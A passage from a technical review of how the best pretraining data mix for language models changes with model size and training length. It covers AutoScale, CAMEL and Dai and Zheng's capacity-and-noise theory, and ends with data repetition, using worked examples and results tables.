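At each token count, they trained the model on equal weights, then again with each domain's weight multiplied by three and divided by three, which takes 15 runs for seven domains. They fitted a power law to each domain's effect on the loss and calculated the best weights. They did this at 0.3 and 1.2 billion tokens, then trained the model on each set of weights at both token counts. The results are in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better:

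| Weights | 0.3 billion tokens | 1.2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| Best at 0.3 billion, by RegMix | 46.56 | 27.86 |
| Best at 0.3 billion, by Kang's method | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| Best at 1.2 billion, by Kang's method | 46.31 | 26.97 |

Each set of weights from Kang's method did best at the token count it was tuned for, so neither the exact weights nor the ranking carried over. But weights tuned at a smaller token count were only slightly worse. At 1.2 billion tokens, the weights tuned at 0.3 billion lowered perplexity by 1.02 compared with equal weights, and those tuned at 1.2 billion lowered it by 1.14. The weights from the shorter runs therefore achieved 89 per cent of the gain, and the difference is small enough for run-to-run noise to matter.

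The RegMix weights, also tuned at 0.3 billion tokens, did much worse. At 0.3 billion tokens they gave three quarters as much gain as Kang's weights, but at 1.2 billion they gave a gain of only 0.25, or 22 per cent of the available gain. Two mixes that both do well on short runs can perform very differently on longer ones.

Over the range from 30 million to 1.2 billion tokens, Kang and colleagues found that the best mix for short runs put more weight on Wikipedia and scientific papers, which have a standard format. The more varied web text of C4 and Common Crawl gained weight as the token count grew. To predict the best mix for even longer runs, they assumed that each domain contributes its own power law to the loss. Let D_i be the number of tokens from domain i. The problem is then to minimise

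B_1/D_1^γ_1 + B_2/D_2^γ_2 + … + B_m/D_m^γ_m

with the D_i adding up to the token budget D. At the best mix, one more token lowers the loss by the same amount λ whichever domain it comes from, because otherwise it would pay to move tokens from one domain to another:

γ_i × B_i/D_i^(γ_i+1) = λ

D_i = (γ_i × B_i/λ)^(1/(γ_i+1))

As the budget grows, λ falls and every D_i rises, but the domains with a small γ rise fastest. Those are the domains whose benefit wears off slowly. When the budget goes from one level to a second, each D_i grows by its own factor, and going on to a third level multiplies it by the same factor raised to a power k:

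D_i(third) = D_i(second) × (D_i(second)/D_i(first))^k

The power k is the same for every domain, and the lab chooses it so that the domains' token counts add up to the third budget. Two searches at small budgets are therefore enough to extrapolate to any larger budget.

Suppose the best mix of web text and encyclopedia articles is half and half at 0.3 billion tokens and 57 per cent web text at 0.6 billion. Web tokens then grow from 0.15 to 0.34 billion, a factor of 2.27, and encyclopedia tokens from 0.15 to 0.26 billion, a factor of 1.73. Applying these factors about 3.8 more times brings the total to 10 billion tokens, of which 79 per cent are web text. If the search at 0.6 billion had found 54 per cent instead of 57, the prediction would be 69 per cent. Extrapolation turns a three-point measurement error into a ten-point one, and small searches can easily be off by three points when the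 loss is flat near the best mix.

Kang and colleagues extrapolated from 0.6 billion tokens to 3 and 10 billion. At 3 billion, their mix gave an average perplexity of 21.12 over the seven domains, compared with 21.68 for DoReMi's weights and 21.74 for RegMix's. The comparison leaves out the mix tuned at 0.6 billion tokens and used unchanged, so it doesn't show what the extrapolation adds. The lead also depends on averaging perplexities, which gives more influence to the domains that are hardest to predict. Averaging the losses, which are the logarithms of the perplexities, reverses the order, with 2.95 for Kang's mix, 2.94 for DoReMi's and 2.93 for RegMix's.

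The evidence is stronger for the drift than for the extrapolation. Kang and colleagues say that the trend shows how their method predicts the weights will change, and does not prove that each extrapolated mix is best at its scale.

### CAMEL: a law in which the best mix depends on size

The capacity-aware mixture law, or CAMEL, of Li and colleagues builds the drift into the formula. With N for model size and h for the weights, it is

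L(N, h) = E + K_1/(η_1^α_1 × N^β_1) + … + K_k/(η_k^α_k × N^β_k)

The k terms stand for hidden domains, which are kinds of text that several sources may share. The share of hidden domain i in the mix is η_i = t_i1 h_1 + t_i2 h_2 + …, where t_ij is the proportion of source j that belongs to domain i. Li and colleagues used five hidden domains because fewer underfitted and more overfitted. They derive the formula by assuming that a model divides its parameters among the kinds of text to minimise its training loss.

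This law multiplies the effects of the mix and model size, whereas Shukor's adds them. Its terms shrink at different rates as the model grows, so the slower ones make up a growing share of the remaining loss.

A made-up example has two hidden domains, each identical to one source. The loss above the floor is 1/(h_1^0.25 × N^0.2) + 1/(h_2^0.25 × N^0.4), where h_1 and h_2 are the weights on the two domains and N is model size in multiples of the small model's size. For the small model, equal weights are best. For a model 100 times as large, the first term at equal weights shrinks to 0.40 of its earlier size and the second to 0.16, and the best weight on the first domain rises from 50 to 68 per cent. Keeping equal weights would leave the loss above the floor only about 2 per cent higher than its minimum, even though this law was designed to make the best mix move.

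Li and colleagues applied the law to mid-training, a stage near the end of pretraining in which developers switch to a smaller amount of high-quality text. Each model first trained on its compute-optimal number of tokens, then on 20 billion more. Only those 20 billion came from the mix being tested, which had five sources: English text, Chinese text, code, mathematics and "knowledge", meaning textbooks, academic writing and reference works.

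The models were mixtures of experts, which contain many small sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token, so only a small share of their parameters is active for any one token. The largest model in the fit had 7 billion parameters in total and 150 million active. The target model was about eight times as large by either count, with 55 billion in total and 1.2 billion active.

Li and colleagues fitted the law to 66 runs, with 11 mixes at each of six model sizes. One mix was a hand-designed reference, and each of the other ten raised or lowered one source by 20 per cent of its own weight. The law is therefore based on mixes close to one starting point, whereas RegMix's mixes varied widely.

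They also tested ways to divide a limited number of trial runs among the model sizes. Earlier studies trained the same number of mixes at every size. Li and colleagues compared this with four other allocations, including more runs for small models, more for large ones and more for the middle sizes. The best was an "hourglass", which starts with the smallest and largest sizes and fills in the middle only if compute is left over. This makes sense because the exponents in a scaling law are slopes on a logarithmic scale, and a line's slope is easiest to estimate from points at its two ends. They measured prediction error at a size just above the fitted range, not at 55 billion parameters, and averaged it over ten random draws of the mixes.

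### What the small-model mix lost at 55 billion parameters

Li and colleagues chose a mix for the target model by each of several methods, trained the model on it, and combined its scores on seven benchmarks into a weighted average. The hand-designed mix was a strong baseline, because they had picked it by trying many recipes directly on the target model. The last column below leaves out HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and averages the other six benchmarks with their original weights:

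| How they chose the mix | Weighted average | HumanEval | Average without HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, on the target model | 0.496 | 0.354 | 0.521 |
| On small models, used unchanged | 0.514 | 0.450 | 0.525 |
| Ye's exponential law | 0.519 | 0.353 | 0.548 |
| Shukor's law | 0.526 | 0.421 | 0.545 |
| CAMEL | 0.532 | 0.451 | 0.546 |

CAMEL improved on the hand-designed mix by 0.036. The mix chosen on a small model, with no correction for size, improved on it by half as much, 0.018. It also beat a mix chosen on the full-size model.

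The figure of one half depends heavily on HumanEval, though, which has only 164 problems and accounted for about 80 per cent of the small-model mix's gain. On the other six benchmarks, the small-model mix captured less than a fifth of CAMEL's gain, while all three laws did about equally well. The case for correcting the mix for model size is therefore stronger than the headline scores suggest, and the case for CAMEL over the other laws is weaker. CAMEL's small lead may also come partly from better-placed trial runs, since it used the hourglass allocation and the other laws used the even one.

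The gap between CAMEL and the small-model mix was wider than on this balanced target when Li and colleagues weighted the average towards mathematics or code, and slightly narrower when they weighted it towards knowledge. With more weight on mathematics, the small-model mix scored 0.448, Shukor's law 0.494 and CAMEL 0.497. In the same order, the scores were 0.497, 0.520 and 0.528 with more weight on code, and 0.551, 0.559 and 0.565 with more on knowledge.

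Li and colleagues report that their method needed less than half the compute of earlier ones. The whole search can take less compute than one full training run of the target model.

As the model grew, CAMEL's best mix for the balanced target put more weight on knowledge and less on mathematics and code. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models absorb general knowledge more efficiently. In *AutoScale*, by contrast, Wikipedia and scientific papers lost weight as training got longer. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Kang and colleagues lengthened the training of one model from scratch, while Li and colleagues enlarged the model and varied only the last 20 billion tokens. Neither study supports a general rule such as "larger runs need more reference text", because the direction of the shift depends on whether model size or training length is growing.

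### How wide is the region of good mixes?

The most direct test of the third claim comes from a different problem. After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then reward it for better answers (reinforcement learning, or RL). Both stages need annotated data. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of annotated examples between the two stages, and whether the best division for a small model also works well for a larger one.

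The near-optimal region contains all the divisions whose performance is within a given tolerance of the best. Transfer is measured as the fraction of divisions in the small model's region that are also in the large model's. The experiments tested five divisions, with fine-tuning getting from none to all of the examples, on Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters. The tasks were mathematics, following instructions, summarisation and helpfulness.

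The exact best division did not always transfer, particularly in the Qwen 2.5 models, but the regions transferred more reliably. Wang and colleagues recommend finding the region on the smallest model in a family and using its midpoint for the larger ones. In their runs on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this gave a division within 5 per cent of the large model's best in 94.3 per cent of cases, and within 10 per cent in 97.1 per cent.

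Part of that success comes simply from the width of the region. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, the region covered 55 to 75 per cent of possible divisions for most tasks, so a division picked at random would succeed more than half the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a wider region on the large model automatically increases the overlap. They also found that regions generally get wider as models grow, partly because the tolerance is a percentage of the best score, so a higher best score allows a larger absolute gap.

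Tolerances of this size are too loose for choosing a training mix. In Li's test, the hand-designed mix scored 93 per cent as high as the best one, so every mix in the table would have passed a 10 per cent tolerance, making the search pointless. The unchanged small-model mix would have passed a 5 per cent tolerance even though it lost half of the gain. In Kang's test at 1.2 billion tokens, equal weights were within 5 per cent of the best perplexity. The share of the available gain that a small-model mix keeps is more informative than its distance from the best score.

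The annotation study is also only an analogy for pretraining. It splits a budget between two consecutive stages, so there is only one number to choose, while a pretraining mix can have 20 or more domains. Its tasks closely matched the training data, and its main runs used budgets of at most 15,000 examples.

### Combining small and large runs

A lab can run its trials at more than one model size. In *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) choose the model size for each trial along with the mix. They fit a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to all the runs so far, and use it to predict the score of any mix at any model size and how uncertain that prediction is. They assume that similar mixes get similar scores and that results at one size carry some information about results at another. At each step, the method picks the mix and model size that should give the most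 information, per unit of compute, about the best possible score.

The method selected model sizes automatically, running almost only small models at first, then a range of sizes, and finally mostly large ones. It came close to its best result during the first phase. This would be expected if small models can identify the region of good mixes but only large ones can locate the best mix within it. By the researchers' measure, the search for the best mix for a 7-billion-parameter model was more than 500 per cent faster than with RegMix.

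One study tested this on instruction tuning, in which a pretrained model learns from examples of requests and answers. It used 460 runs, covering models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 17 source datasets, to estimate how much each dataset's weight mattered for each benchmark. The estimates for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models were fairly similar, but many more datasets seemed to matter for the smallest model. The gap between the best and worst mixes was also smaller in the larger models. Both findings suggest that a small model used to choose a mix should not be too much smaller than the target model. The pattern may not hold for pretraining, though, because a pretrained model already knows a great deal before instruction tuning starts.

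### What developers do

In practice, developers still choose much of the mix by hand. OpenAI gave Wikipedia extra weight in GPT-3's training data because it considered Wikipedia high quality. Kang and colleagues say that many industry pipelines rely on trial and error, citing Gopher and Llama 3 as examples. Other pipelines reuse the data-mix weights of an earlier model.

Developers of multilingual models often set the language mix with a formula, which requires no search. The survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues describes temperature-based sampling, in which each language's weight is proportional to its share of the available text raised to the power 1/T. At T = 1, the weights match the available data, and a larger T makes them more equal. With T = 1.43, the value used for mBERT, a language with a thousandth as much text as English gets about 1/126 of English's weight. With T = 3.33, the value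 used for XLM-R and mT5, it gets about an eighth. The formula doesn't include model size, so a lab that keeps the same T for a larger model is assuming that the right balance between languages stays the same. The survey describes simple rules like this as a strong baseline and still the usual starting point.

One way to choose a data mix for a large model is to fit a scaling law to several small models for each candidate mix, then pick the mix with the best predicted performance at full size. Magnusson and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 technical report as an example of this method. In *DataDecide*, their own versions of it did no better than ranking the mixes by how well small models performed.

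Meta adjusted Llama 3's data mix in every round of post-training to improve the model's scores on many benchmarks. The final mix repeated some high-quality sources several times and downsampled others, according to a passage that Chen, Ouyang and colleagues quote. Such rounds are short compared with pretraining, so a lab can often test mixes on the full-size model instead of relying on results from a smaller one.

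## Why would the best mix change with scale?

Kang and colleagues found in their experiments that the best weights shifted as training got longer, and in the law that Li and colleagues fitted, they change as the model grows. Chen and colleagues note that the best mix also changes with scale in BiMix. In the additive law of Shukor and colleagues, it stays the same. Comparing fitted curves can't show what the best mix would be for a run a thousand times larger, because each curve's extrapolation depends on the form chosen for it. With a theory of where the loss comes from, we could work out when the best mix should change.

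Rui Dai and Shuran Zheng propose an explanation in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*. They start from a simple picture of a model that learns skills, find that it predicts the wrong best mix, and correct it by adding a second source of loss.

### Common skills first

Suppose that knowledge comes in separate pieces, or skills, such as a rule of grammar, a date or a Python idiom. A few skills come up constantly and most come up rarely. Rank the skills of one domain from the most to the least frequent, and assume that frequency falls with rank k as 1/k^(1+b), where b is above zero. Each unlearned skill costs the model a fixed amount of loss whenever it comes up, so a model with room for x skills does best to learn the x most frequent ones. Adding up the frequencies of all the rest gives the loss that remains:

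c/x^b

Here c is a constant for the domain. If the room for skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, this term is Hoffmann's size penalty A/N^α, with b as the exponent α. With b = 1/3, doubling the room cuts the remaining loss by 21 per cent.

To cover several domains, Dai and Zheng assume that domains share their common skills and differ in their rare ones. Python files, web pages and mathematics papers all require some basic logic and arithmetic, but few web pages require knowing the arguments of an obscure library function. They also assume that the model is large enough to have learned everything the domains share, so the mix affects only how the remaining capacity is divided among the domains' rare skills.

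### Two domains competing for capacity

Take two domains and let N stand for the number of skills the model can hold, ignoring the shared ones. Training lowers the average loss over the training mix, so each domain counts in proportion to its weight. The model should divide its capacity into x_1 and x_2 so as to minimise

h_1 c_1/x_1^b + h_2 c_2/x_2^b, with x_1 + x_2 = N

At the minimum, one more unit of capacity lowers the training loss equally in either domain:

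b h_1 c_1/x_1^(b+1) = b h_2 c_2/x_2^(b+1)

x_1/x_2 = (h_1 c_1/(h_2 c_2))^(1/(b+1))

A domain gets more of the capacity if it has a larger weight or if unlearned skills add more to its loss. The split depends on the weights but not on N.

Here is a made-up case with web text and code, where b = 1/3, both c's are 1, and the target is 80 per cent web text and 20 per cent code. The losses are in units of 1/N^(1/3):

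| Share of code in training | Capacity that goes to code | Loss on web text | Loss on code | Loss on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 1.060 | 1.837 | 1.216 |
| 20% | 26% | 1.106 | 1.564 | 1.198 |
| 40% | 42% | 1.202 | 1.331 | 1.228 |

In the capacity picture, going from 20 to 40 per cent code raises the loss on web text by 9 per cent, because rare code skills take up capacity that rare web skills used to occupy. A shortage of web text can't be the cause, since this picture has no limit on tokens. BiMix leaves out this effect of one domain's weight on another domain's loss, and the exponential law describes it with a separate coefficient for every pair of domains. The capacity picture needs only three coefficients per domain (b, c and the irreducible loss).

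The best of the three mixes is the one that matches the target. A model trained on the target mix divides its capacity to minimise the target loss, so a model trained to minimise the loss on any other mix can't have a lower target loss. This holds for any model size and any number of domains, even if their exponents differ. If capacity competition were the only factor, the best mix would therefore be the target mix at every scale.

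Experiments contradict the idea that the best training mix matches the target mix. Shukor and colleagues, for example, found that the two usually differed when the target was a blend. Dai and Zheng therefore treat the idea as flawed and look for what it leaves out.

### Too few examples of each skill

The missing part is that a model can have room for a skill and still not see it often enough to learn it. To include this, Dai and Zheng turn to linear regression, where they can calculate the course of training. Their data contain infinitely many patterns, which play the role of skills, and the strength of the patterns falls as a power law of their rank in each domain. The model keeps the N patterns that are strongest in the training mix and learns from a stream of D examples, seeing each one once. The loss on domain i then comes out as approximately

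L_i = c_i/x_i^b_i + A_i/(D h_i)^a_i + E_i

The first term is the capacity penalty, with the same x_i as before. The second depends only on D h_i, the number of tokens from domain i. Dai and Zheng call it the noise term, although their proof assumes that it comes mostly from patterns the model has only partly learned and little from random errors in the examples. E_i is the domain's irreducible loss, which, unlike in Shukor's laws, does not depend on the mix.

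In the linear model, a single number sets both exponents, since a = b/(1+b). If b is 1/3, a is 1/4. Real language models don't fit this relation well. Besiroglu's refit of the Chinchilla data has a size exponent of 0.348, which would imply a token exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.366. When Dai and Zheng fit their formula to language models, they drop the link between the exponents and let a and b vary independently.

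### Equal exponents keep the mix fixed

Suppose that the model is so large that only the noise term matters, and that every domain has the same exponent a. With target weights w_i, the problem is to minimise the sum of w_i A_i/(D h_i)^a over weights that add up to one. At the best mix, moving a token from one domain to another gains nothing, so this quantity is the same for every domain:

a w_i A_i/(D^a × h_i^(a+1))

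D^a is a common factor and drops out, which leaves

h_i proportional to (w_i A_i)^(1/(a+1))

The expression for these weights contains neither D nor N, so a lab could find them with a short run of a small model and use them at any scale.

The weights also differ from the target. For the same target of 80 per cent web text and 20 per cent code, with a = 1/4, the best mix has 25 per cent code if both A's are equal, because the power 1/(a+1) is below one and brings the weights closer together. If code has twice the A of web text, so that the model needs more tokens to learn it equally well, the best mix has 36 per cent code. The theory thus explains why the best mix contains more of the domains that are harder to learn.

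### Unequal exponents make it drift

If the exponents differ, D no longer cancels. For two domains, the condition becomes

h_2^(a_2+1)/h_1^(a_1+1) = (w_2 A_2 a_2)/(w_1 A_1 a_1) × D^(a_1−a_2)

If domain 1 has the smaller exponent, the power of D is negative, and the share of this slower domain rises as D grows.

Suppose that a is 0.2 for the slow domain and 0.4 for the fast one, and that an even mix is best at 10 billion tokens. The last column of the table shows how much higher the noise part of the loss would be if the lab kept the even mix:

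| Tokens | Best share of the slow domain | Extra noise loss with an even mix |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 50% | 0 |
| 100 billion | 59% | 0.5% |
| 1 trillion | 67% | 1.8% |
| 10 trillion | 74% | 3.5% |

Even though one exponent is twice the other in this example, a mix that is right at 10 billion tokens is still nearly right at 100 billion. A mix chosen in a small run becomes noticeably worse than the best one when the main run is a hundred or more times as long.

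*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) analyses this case for any number of domains, solving the same minimisation that Kang and colleagues used to extrapolate their weights. As D grows without bound, the mix approaches one made up entirely of the domains with the smallest exponent. The share of a faster domain shrinks as a power of D, but the power can be tiny. In the example it is 1/7, so the fast domain would still have 5 per cent of the mix after a run about 500 million times as long as the first. No lab will get near the limiting mix, so the drift towards it matters more than the limit itself.

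The best number of tokens from each domain rises with the budget, so a lab could keep to the best mix as it changes during a single run. Zhao and Ren show that the lab should draw each new token from domain i with probability proportional to h_i/(a_i+1), where h_i is the domain's best share of all tokens so far. At the point where the even mix is best, 54 per cent of new tokens should come from the slow domain. The cumulative mix would then be the best one whenever the lab stopped, so it would not have to choose the stopping point in advance. This relies on the order of the tokens making no difference, because their formula depends only on the total from each domain.

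Differing exponents also change the best split between parameters and tokens. As the slow domains make up more of the loss, total loss falls more slowly with D. In the example, the effective token exponent drops from 0.29 at 10 billion tokens to 0.25 at 10 trillion. With a size exponent of 1/3, the best N would grow as C^0.47 at the start of that range and as C^0.42 at the end, so a growing share of added compute should go to tokens.

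How far this applies depends on the domains. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, audio has a larger token exponent than text, so audio's best share of the mix should fall as training gets longer. For different kinds of text, the best evidence is indirect. The drift towards varied web text in Kang and colleagues' runs is what we would expect if web text had the smaller exponent.

### What if capacity and noise both matter?

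Most training runs have both kinds of loss. The next step is an inference from Dai and Zheng's formula and not a result that they state. Let every domain have the same b and the same a. The capacity that each domain gets is then N times a share that depends only on the weights, so we can take N and D outside the sums:

L = F(h)/N^b + G(h)/D^a + E

F(h) collects the capacity penalties of the domains and G(h) their noise. This is Hoffmann's law with a mix-dependent A and B, so the balance condition from Hoffmann's law applies:

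b F(h)/N^b = a G(h)/D^a

Putting this back into the loss gives the lowest loss that a mix can reach with compute budget C:

constant × F(h)^(a/(a+b)) × G(h)^(b/(a+b))/C^(ab/(a+b)) + E

If the exponents are equal across domains and the lab keeps to the compute-optimal path, increasing C divides the reducible loss of every mix by the same number. The ranking of mixes found with a small model therefore holds for a large one.

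In the same example, with 20 per cent code in the target, A twice as large for code, a = 1/4 and b = 1/3, the best mix on the compute-optimal path has 30 per cent code at every budget. If a lab leaves this path, the best mix changes even though the exponents are equal. If it enlarges the model but keeps the token count fixed, noise increasingly dominates and the best share of code rises towards 36 per cent. If it trains the same model on more tokens, capacity increasingly dominates and the best share falls towards the target's 20 per cent.

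The theory predicts that longer training and larger models shift the best mix in opposite directions. This may help explain why the best mix shifted differently when Kang and colleagues lengthened training than when Li and colleagues enlarged the model.

Small departures from the path change the best mix only slightly. Under Hoffmann's rule, N and D grow in equal proportion, so in this example N grows slightly faster than the formula specifies. After a thousandfold increase in both, the best share of code would rise from 30 to 32 per cent. Unequal exponents are a much bigger problem for transfer.

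The proof assumes that N^(1+b) grows faster than D, but in the linear model the two grow at the same rate along the compute-optimal path. The theorem therefore covers runs in which noise increasingly dominates, and the result for the compute-optimal path assumes that the formula still holds just outside the proof's conditions.

### How well the formula fits real models

Dai and Zheng first tested the formula on the 64 models with 1 billion parameters that Liu and colleagues had trained on random mixes of 17 Pile domains. They fitted each formula to some of the mixes and predicted the loss on the others:

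| Formula | Free parameters for 17 domains | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity and noise | 85 | 1.53% |
| Capacity only | 51 | 2.06% |
| Additive law | 595 | 2.21% |
| BiMix | 34 | 2.96% |
| RegMix | 289 | 6.48% |
| Exponential law | 323 | 6.99% |

The comparison favours formulas with few parameters. The additive law needs 35 coefficients for each domain, and 64 runs provide at most 64 measurements to fit them to. With several hundred runs, it might well have done best. But having few parameters doesn't fully explain the result, because BiMix has even fewer than the capacity formulas and did worse. Leaving out the other domains, as BiMix does, seems to reduce accuracy.

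A formula with low error can still give a poor mix. The capacity-only formula had a lower error than the additive law, but its predicted best mix is always the same as the target's. Adding the noise term cut the error by only half a percentage point but completely changed the predicted best mix. Judging whether a predicted mix is good requires training a model on it.

Dai and Zheng did this in four settings. They trained 200-million-parameter models on four domains (Wikipedia, GitHub, StackExchange and old books), and models of 122 and 310 million parameters on the seven domains of SlimPajama. In these three settings, the target weighted every domain equally, and the mix from their formula reached a lower loss than an even mix or the mixes from the four rival laws. In the fourth setting, with 17 domains, the target was Pile-CC alone, and the formula's mix again did better than the additive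 law's. But the formula implies that the best mix for a single target domain is that domain alone, so finding that a model trained on Pile-CC predicts Pile-CC well reveals little about how the theory balances domains.

### Predicting the drift

The extrapolation tests matter most for this question. Dai and Zheng fitted the formula to only small models, then used it to work out the best mix at the small scale and the mix that should be best at a larger scale. They trained the larger model on each mix.

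| | Four domains | Seven domains |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the fit | 200 million parameters, 8 billion tokens | 122 million parameters, 10 billion tokens |
| Larger model | 700 million parameters, 16 billion tokens | 1 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens |
| Mix for the larger scale against the small-scale mix | Lower loss | Lower loss |
| Mix for the larger scale against the additive law's mix | Lower loss | Equal loss |

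In both settings, the best mix changed, and the formula predicted the change well enough to gain from it. The tie at 1 billion parameters is also a good result, because Shukor's fit included runs at that scale.

But we can't tell from these tests why the mix moved. The four-domain models went from 40 tokens per parameter to 23, and the seven-domain models from 82 to 30. Both steps enlarged the model much faster than the data, which shifts the loss from capacity towards noise and moves the best mix even if all the exponents are equal. Testing whether the exponents differ between domains would require increasing N and D along the compute-optimal path. If the best mix did not change along that path, small proxy models would be more reliable for choosing a mix than these two experiments suggest.

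Zhao and Ren tested their method on the same 17 domains, using Liu's models with 1 million parameters to make predictions for those with 1 billion. They report that it cut the error in predicting the effect of the mix at the larger scale by up to 59 per cent, and that choosing a mix using the small models did not hurt performance at 1 billion parameters. However, the mixes in that collection are unusually easy to rank.

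### What the theory assumes

The assumption that domains have separate rare skills is not strictly true, since code comments contain prose and StackExchange answers contain code. Dai and Zheng argue that this overlap matters little, because a skill that appears in several domains keeps roughly the same total frequency when the mix changes. Whether the model learns it hardly depends on the mix, so it adds a nearly constant amount to the loss. They tested this on synthetic data in which up to 40 per cent of the rare skills belonged to more than one domain, and the fitting error stayed low.

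That check covers only random overlap in data that otherwise obey the theory, whereas in real data some pairs of sources overlap far more than others. It also tests only the fit, and a formula that treats skills as separate could predict losses well and still put too much weight on two sources that teach the same things. Dai and Zheng say that modelling the overlap might improve the choice of mix for closely related domains.

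Linear regression is a more drastic simplification. The patterns in the linear model exist before training, and the model keeps the N strongest ones by construction. A neural network has to discover its own features, and the proof doesn't show that it divides its capacity optimally. The noise term also becomes infinite when a domain has zero weight, so the proof requires a minimum weight for every domain (1 per cent, for instance), and the fits leave out runs in which any domain has zero weight. Zhao and Ren suggest adding a small constant to every weight to represent the vocabulary and grammar that a model picks up from other text. With that constant, the best weight for an unimportant domain can be exactly zero.

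The largest model in any of these tests had 1 billion parameters. An extrapolation by a factor of eight in model size and three in tokens is encouraging, but a lab planning a run a thousand times larger would be relying on exponents measured over a narrow range.

### Facts that a small model never learns

Dai and Zheng's loss changes smoothly with the weights because skills in each domain range from common to rare. If all the rare skills in a source are equally rare, the same competition for capacity produces a jump. Gu and colleagues show this in experiments in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*.

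In one experiment, models were trained on educational web text mixed with generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. A model counted as knowing a fact if it correctly completed a sentence about it, such as one giving a person's birthplace. With 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens, small models knew almost none of the facts. Above a certain model size, accuracy rose abruptly to more than 60 per cent, and that size was smaller when biographies made up more of the mix.

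The share of biographies had a threshold too. A 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies scored near zero when they made up 30 per cent of its data, and 80 per cent when they made up 40 per cent. Longer training didn't help below the threshold. With a 20 per cent share, a 70-million-parameter model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times over 512 billion tokens and still learned almost none.

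To see why, compare what one more unit of capacity is worth in each source. Let r be the share of biographies, p the frequency of each fact within them, and A/M^α the size penalty on web text for capacity M. Every fact is equally common, so a unit of capacity spent on facts always lowers the training loss by r × p. A unit spent on web text lowers it by (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1), which shrinks as the model grows. A small model should therefore spend everything on web text. Facts become worth learning only when

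r × p > (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1)

For small r, the threshold share is proportional to 1/(p × M^(α+1)). Gu and colleagues measured α at 0.283 on the web text, so a model ten times as large should be able to learn facts that are 19 times as rare. In a separate experiment with biographies of widely varying frequency, they measured an exponent of 1.15 instead of the predicted 1.28, which lowers the factor from 19 to 14.

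This is the worst case for a proxy model. Suppose a lab compares small models trained with and without a source of specialist facts, and the models are below the threshold. They seem to learn nothing from the source, and it takes capacity or tokens away from everything else. The lab therefore drops it, even though the full-size model might have learned most of those facts.

The threshold also depends on how often the model sees each biography, not only on the domain weight. Gu and colleagues kept the share of biographies in the mix fixed but removed some of them, so the model saw each remaining one more often. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the full set, but after training on half of it, the model correctly answered 37 per cent of the questions about the full set. With 62.5 per cent of the set, its accuracy was again near zero. Two mixes with the same domain weights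 can therefore give very different results, but a formula whose only inputs are N, D and h would predict the same loss for both.

A real source such as Wikipedia mixes well-known facts, obscure ones and long explanations, each with its own threshold, so Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be much less visible there. They still found signs of the thresholds in Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Using the page views of Wikipedia articles as a rough measure of how common a fact is, they estimated how popular a fact had to be before a model reliably knew it. That level fell roughly as a power law as models got larger, though at a different rate in each family. A proxy model's overall loss on Wikipedia can therefore fall smoothly while the model learns none of the rarer facts, which are what a larger model would learn from more Wikipedia data.

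## What if the best source is too small and must be repeated?

Like Hoffmann's law, the mixing laws described so far assume that fresh text never runs out. They predict the same loss whether a model trains on a billion fresh tokens of German or makes 20 passes over the same 50 million. A lab usually has enough fresh web text, but it often runs short of the sources it most wants to give extra weight, such as an encyclopedia, mathematics or a language with little text online.

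The repetition count r is the number of times the model goes through a source during training. If the source has U unique tokens and a weight of h in a run of D tokens, then

r = h × D/U

Chinchilla made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia during training. A run ten times as long with the same mixture weights would make 34. A lab that wants to keep the same repetition count in a longer run has to cut the source's weight. This is a reason for the best weights to change in longer runs, separate from the drift that Kang and colleagues found.

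### What a repeated token is worth

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measured how quickly text loses its value as a model sees it repeatedly. The team trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of the web collection C4 for up to 1,500 passes. Every token came from C4 and the model saw each one equally often, so these runs had no mix.

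They kept Hoffmann's formula but replaced D with the effective data, meaning the number of fresh tokens that would be worth as much to the model. If each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, the total is a geometric series, which they approximate as

D_eff = U × (1 + R × (1 − exp(−(r − 1)/R)))

The constant R came out at 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6 per cent less than the previous one. The formula gives these values:

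| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique data | Value of one more token, relative to a fresh one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 94% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 63% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 38% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 8% |

However many passes the model makes, the repeated text is never worth more than 16.4 times as many fresh tokens as it contains.

The best-known result, from Muennighoff and colleagues, is that about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. But most of the loss is irreducible, so a small percentage increase can correspond to a larger difference in training data. By their fitted law, training on about 17 per cent fewer fresh tokens would also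 raise the loss by 0.5 per cent. Four passes are worthwhile for a lab with no fresh text left, but fresh text is still better for a lab that has it.

The formula can predict that a model will stop improving, but not that it will get worse. In some runs, such as those with 44 passes over the data, the loss began to rise partway through training, and the formula badly underestimated the final loss. The researchers excluded known cases like these when fitting the formula.

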